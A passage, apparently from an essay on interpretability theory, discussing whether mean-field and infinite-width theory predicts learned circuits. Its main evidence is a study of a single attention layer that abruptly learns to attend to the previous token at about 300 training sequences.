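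Evidence from other tasks is beginning to appear. In unpublished work with Sergey Alexeev, Vaintrob reports that narrow trained networks and mean-field solutions also share a mechanism on a deep task resembling XOR. The most relevant published paper is *Phase Transitions in Attention*, which studies a single attention layer that must output the previous token at each position. This is the first step of an induction head, the circuit that lets a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The theory gives the posterior probability of different attention patterns, from spreading attention over the whole sequence to attending only to the previous token. At about 300 training sequences, the most probable pattern jumps towards copying the previous token and the loss drops abruptly. The transition also appeared in posterior samples and in networks trained with Adam.

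That is better evidence for premise 4 than anything in the modular addition work, because theory, sampling and ordinary training agree on how much data the mechanism needs. It is less informative about whether infinite-width theory can discover unknown circuits, because the task is again highly symmetric and the calculation considers only mixtures of two attention patterns, one of which is the correct answer. Vaintrob hopes that mean-field methods will explain some of the simpler mechanisms that many neurons share, such as induction heads, but doesn't expect them to account for circuits that depend on a few specialized neurons.
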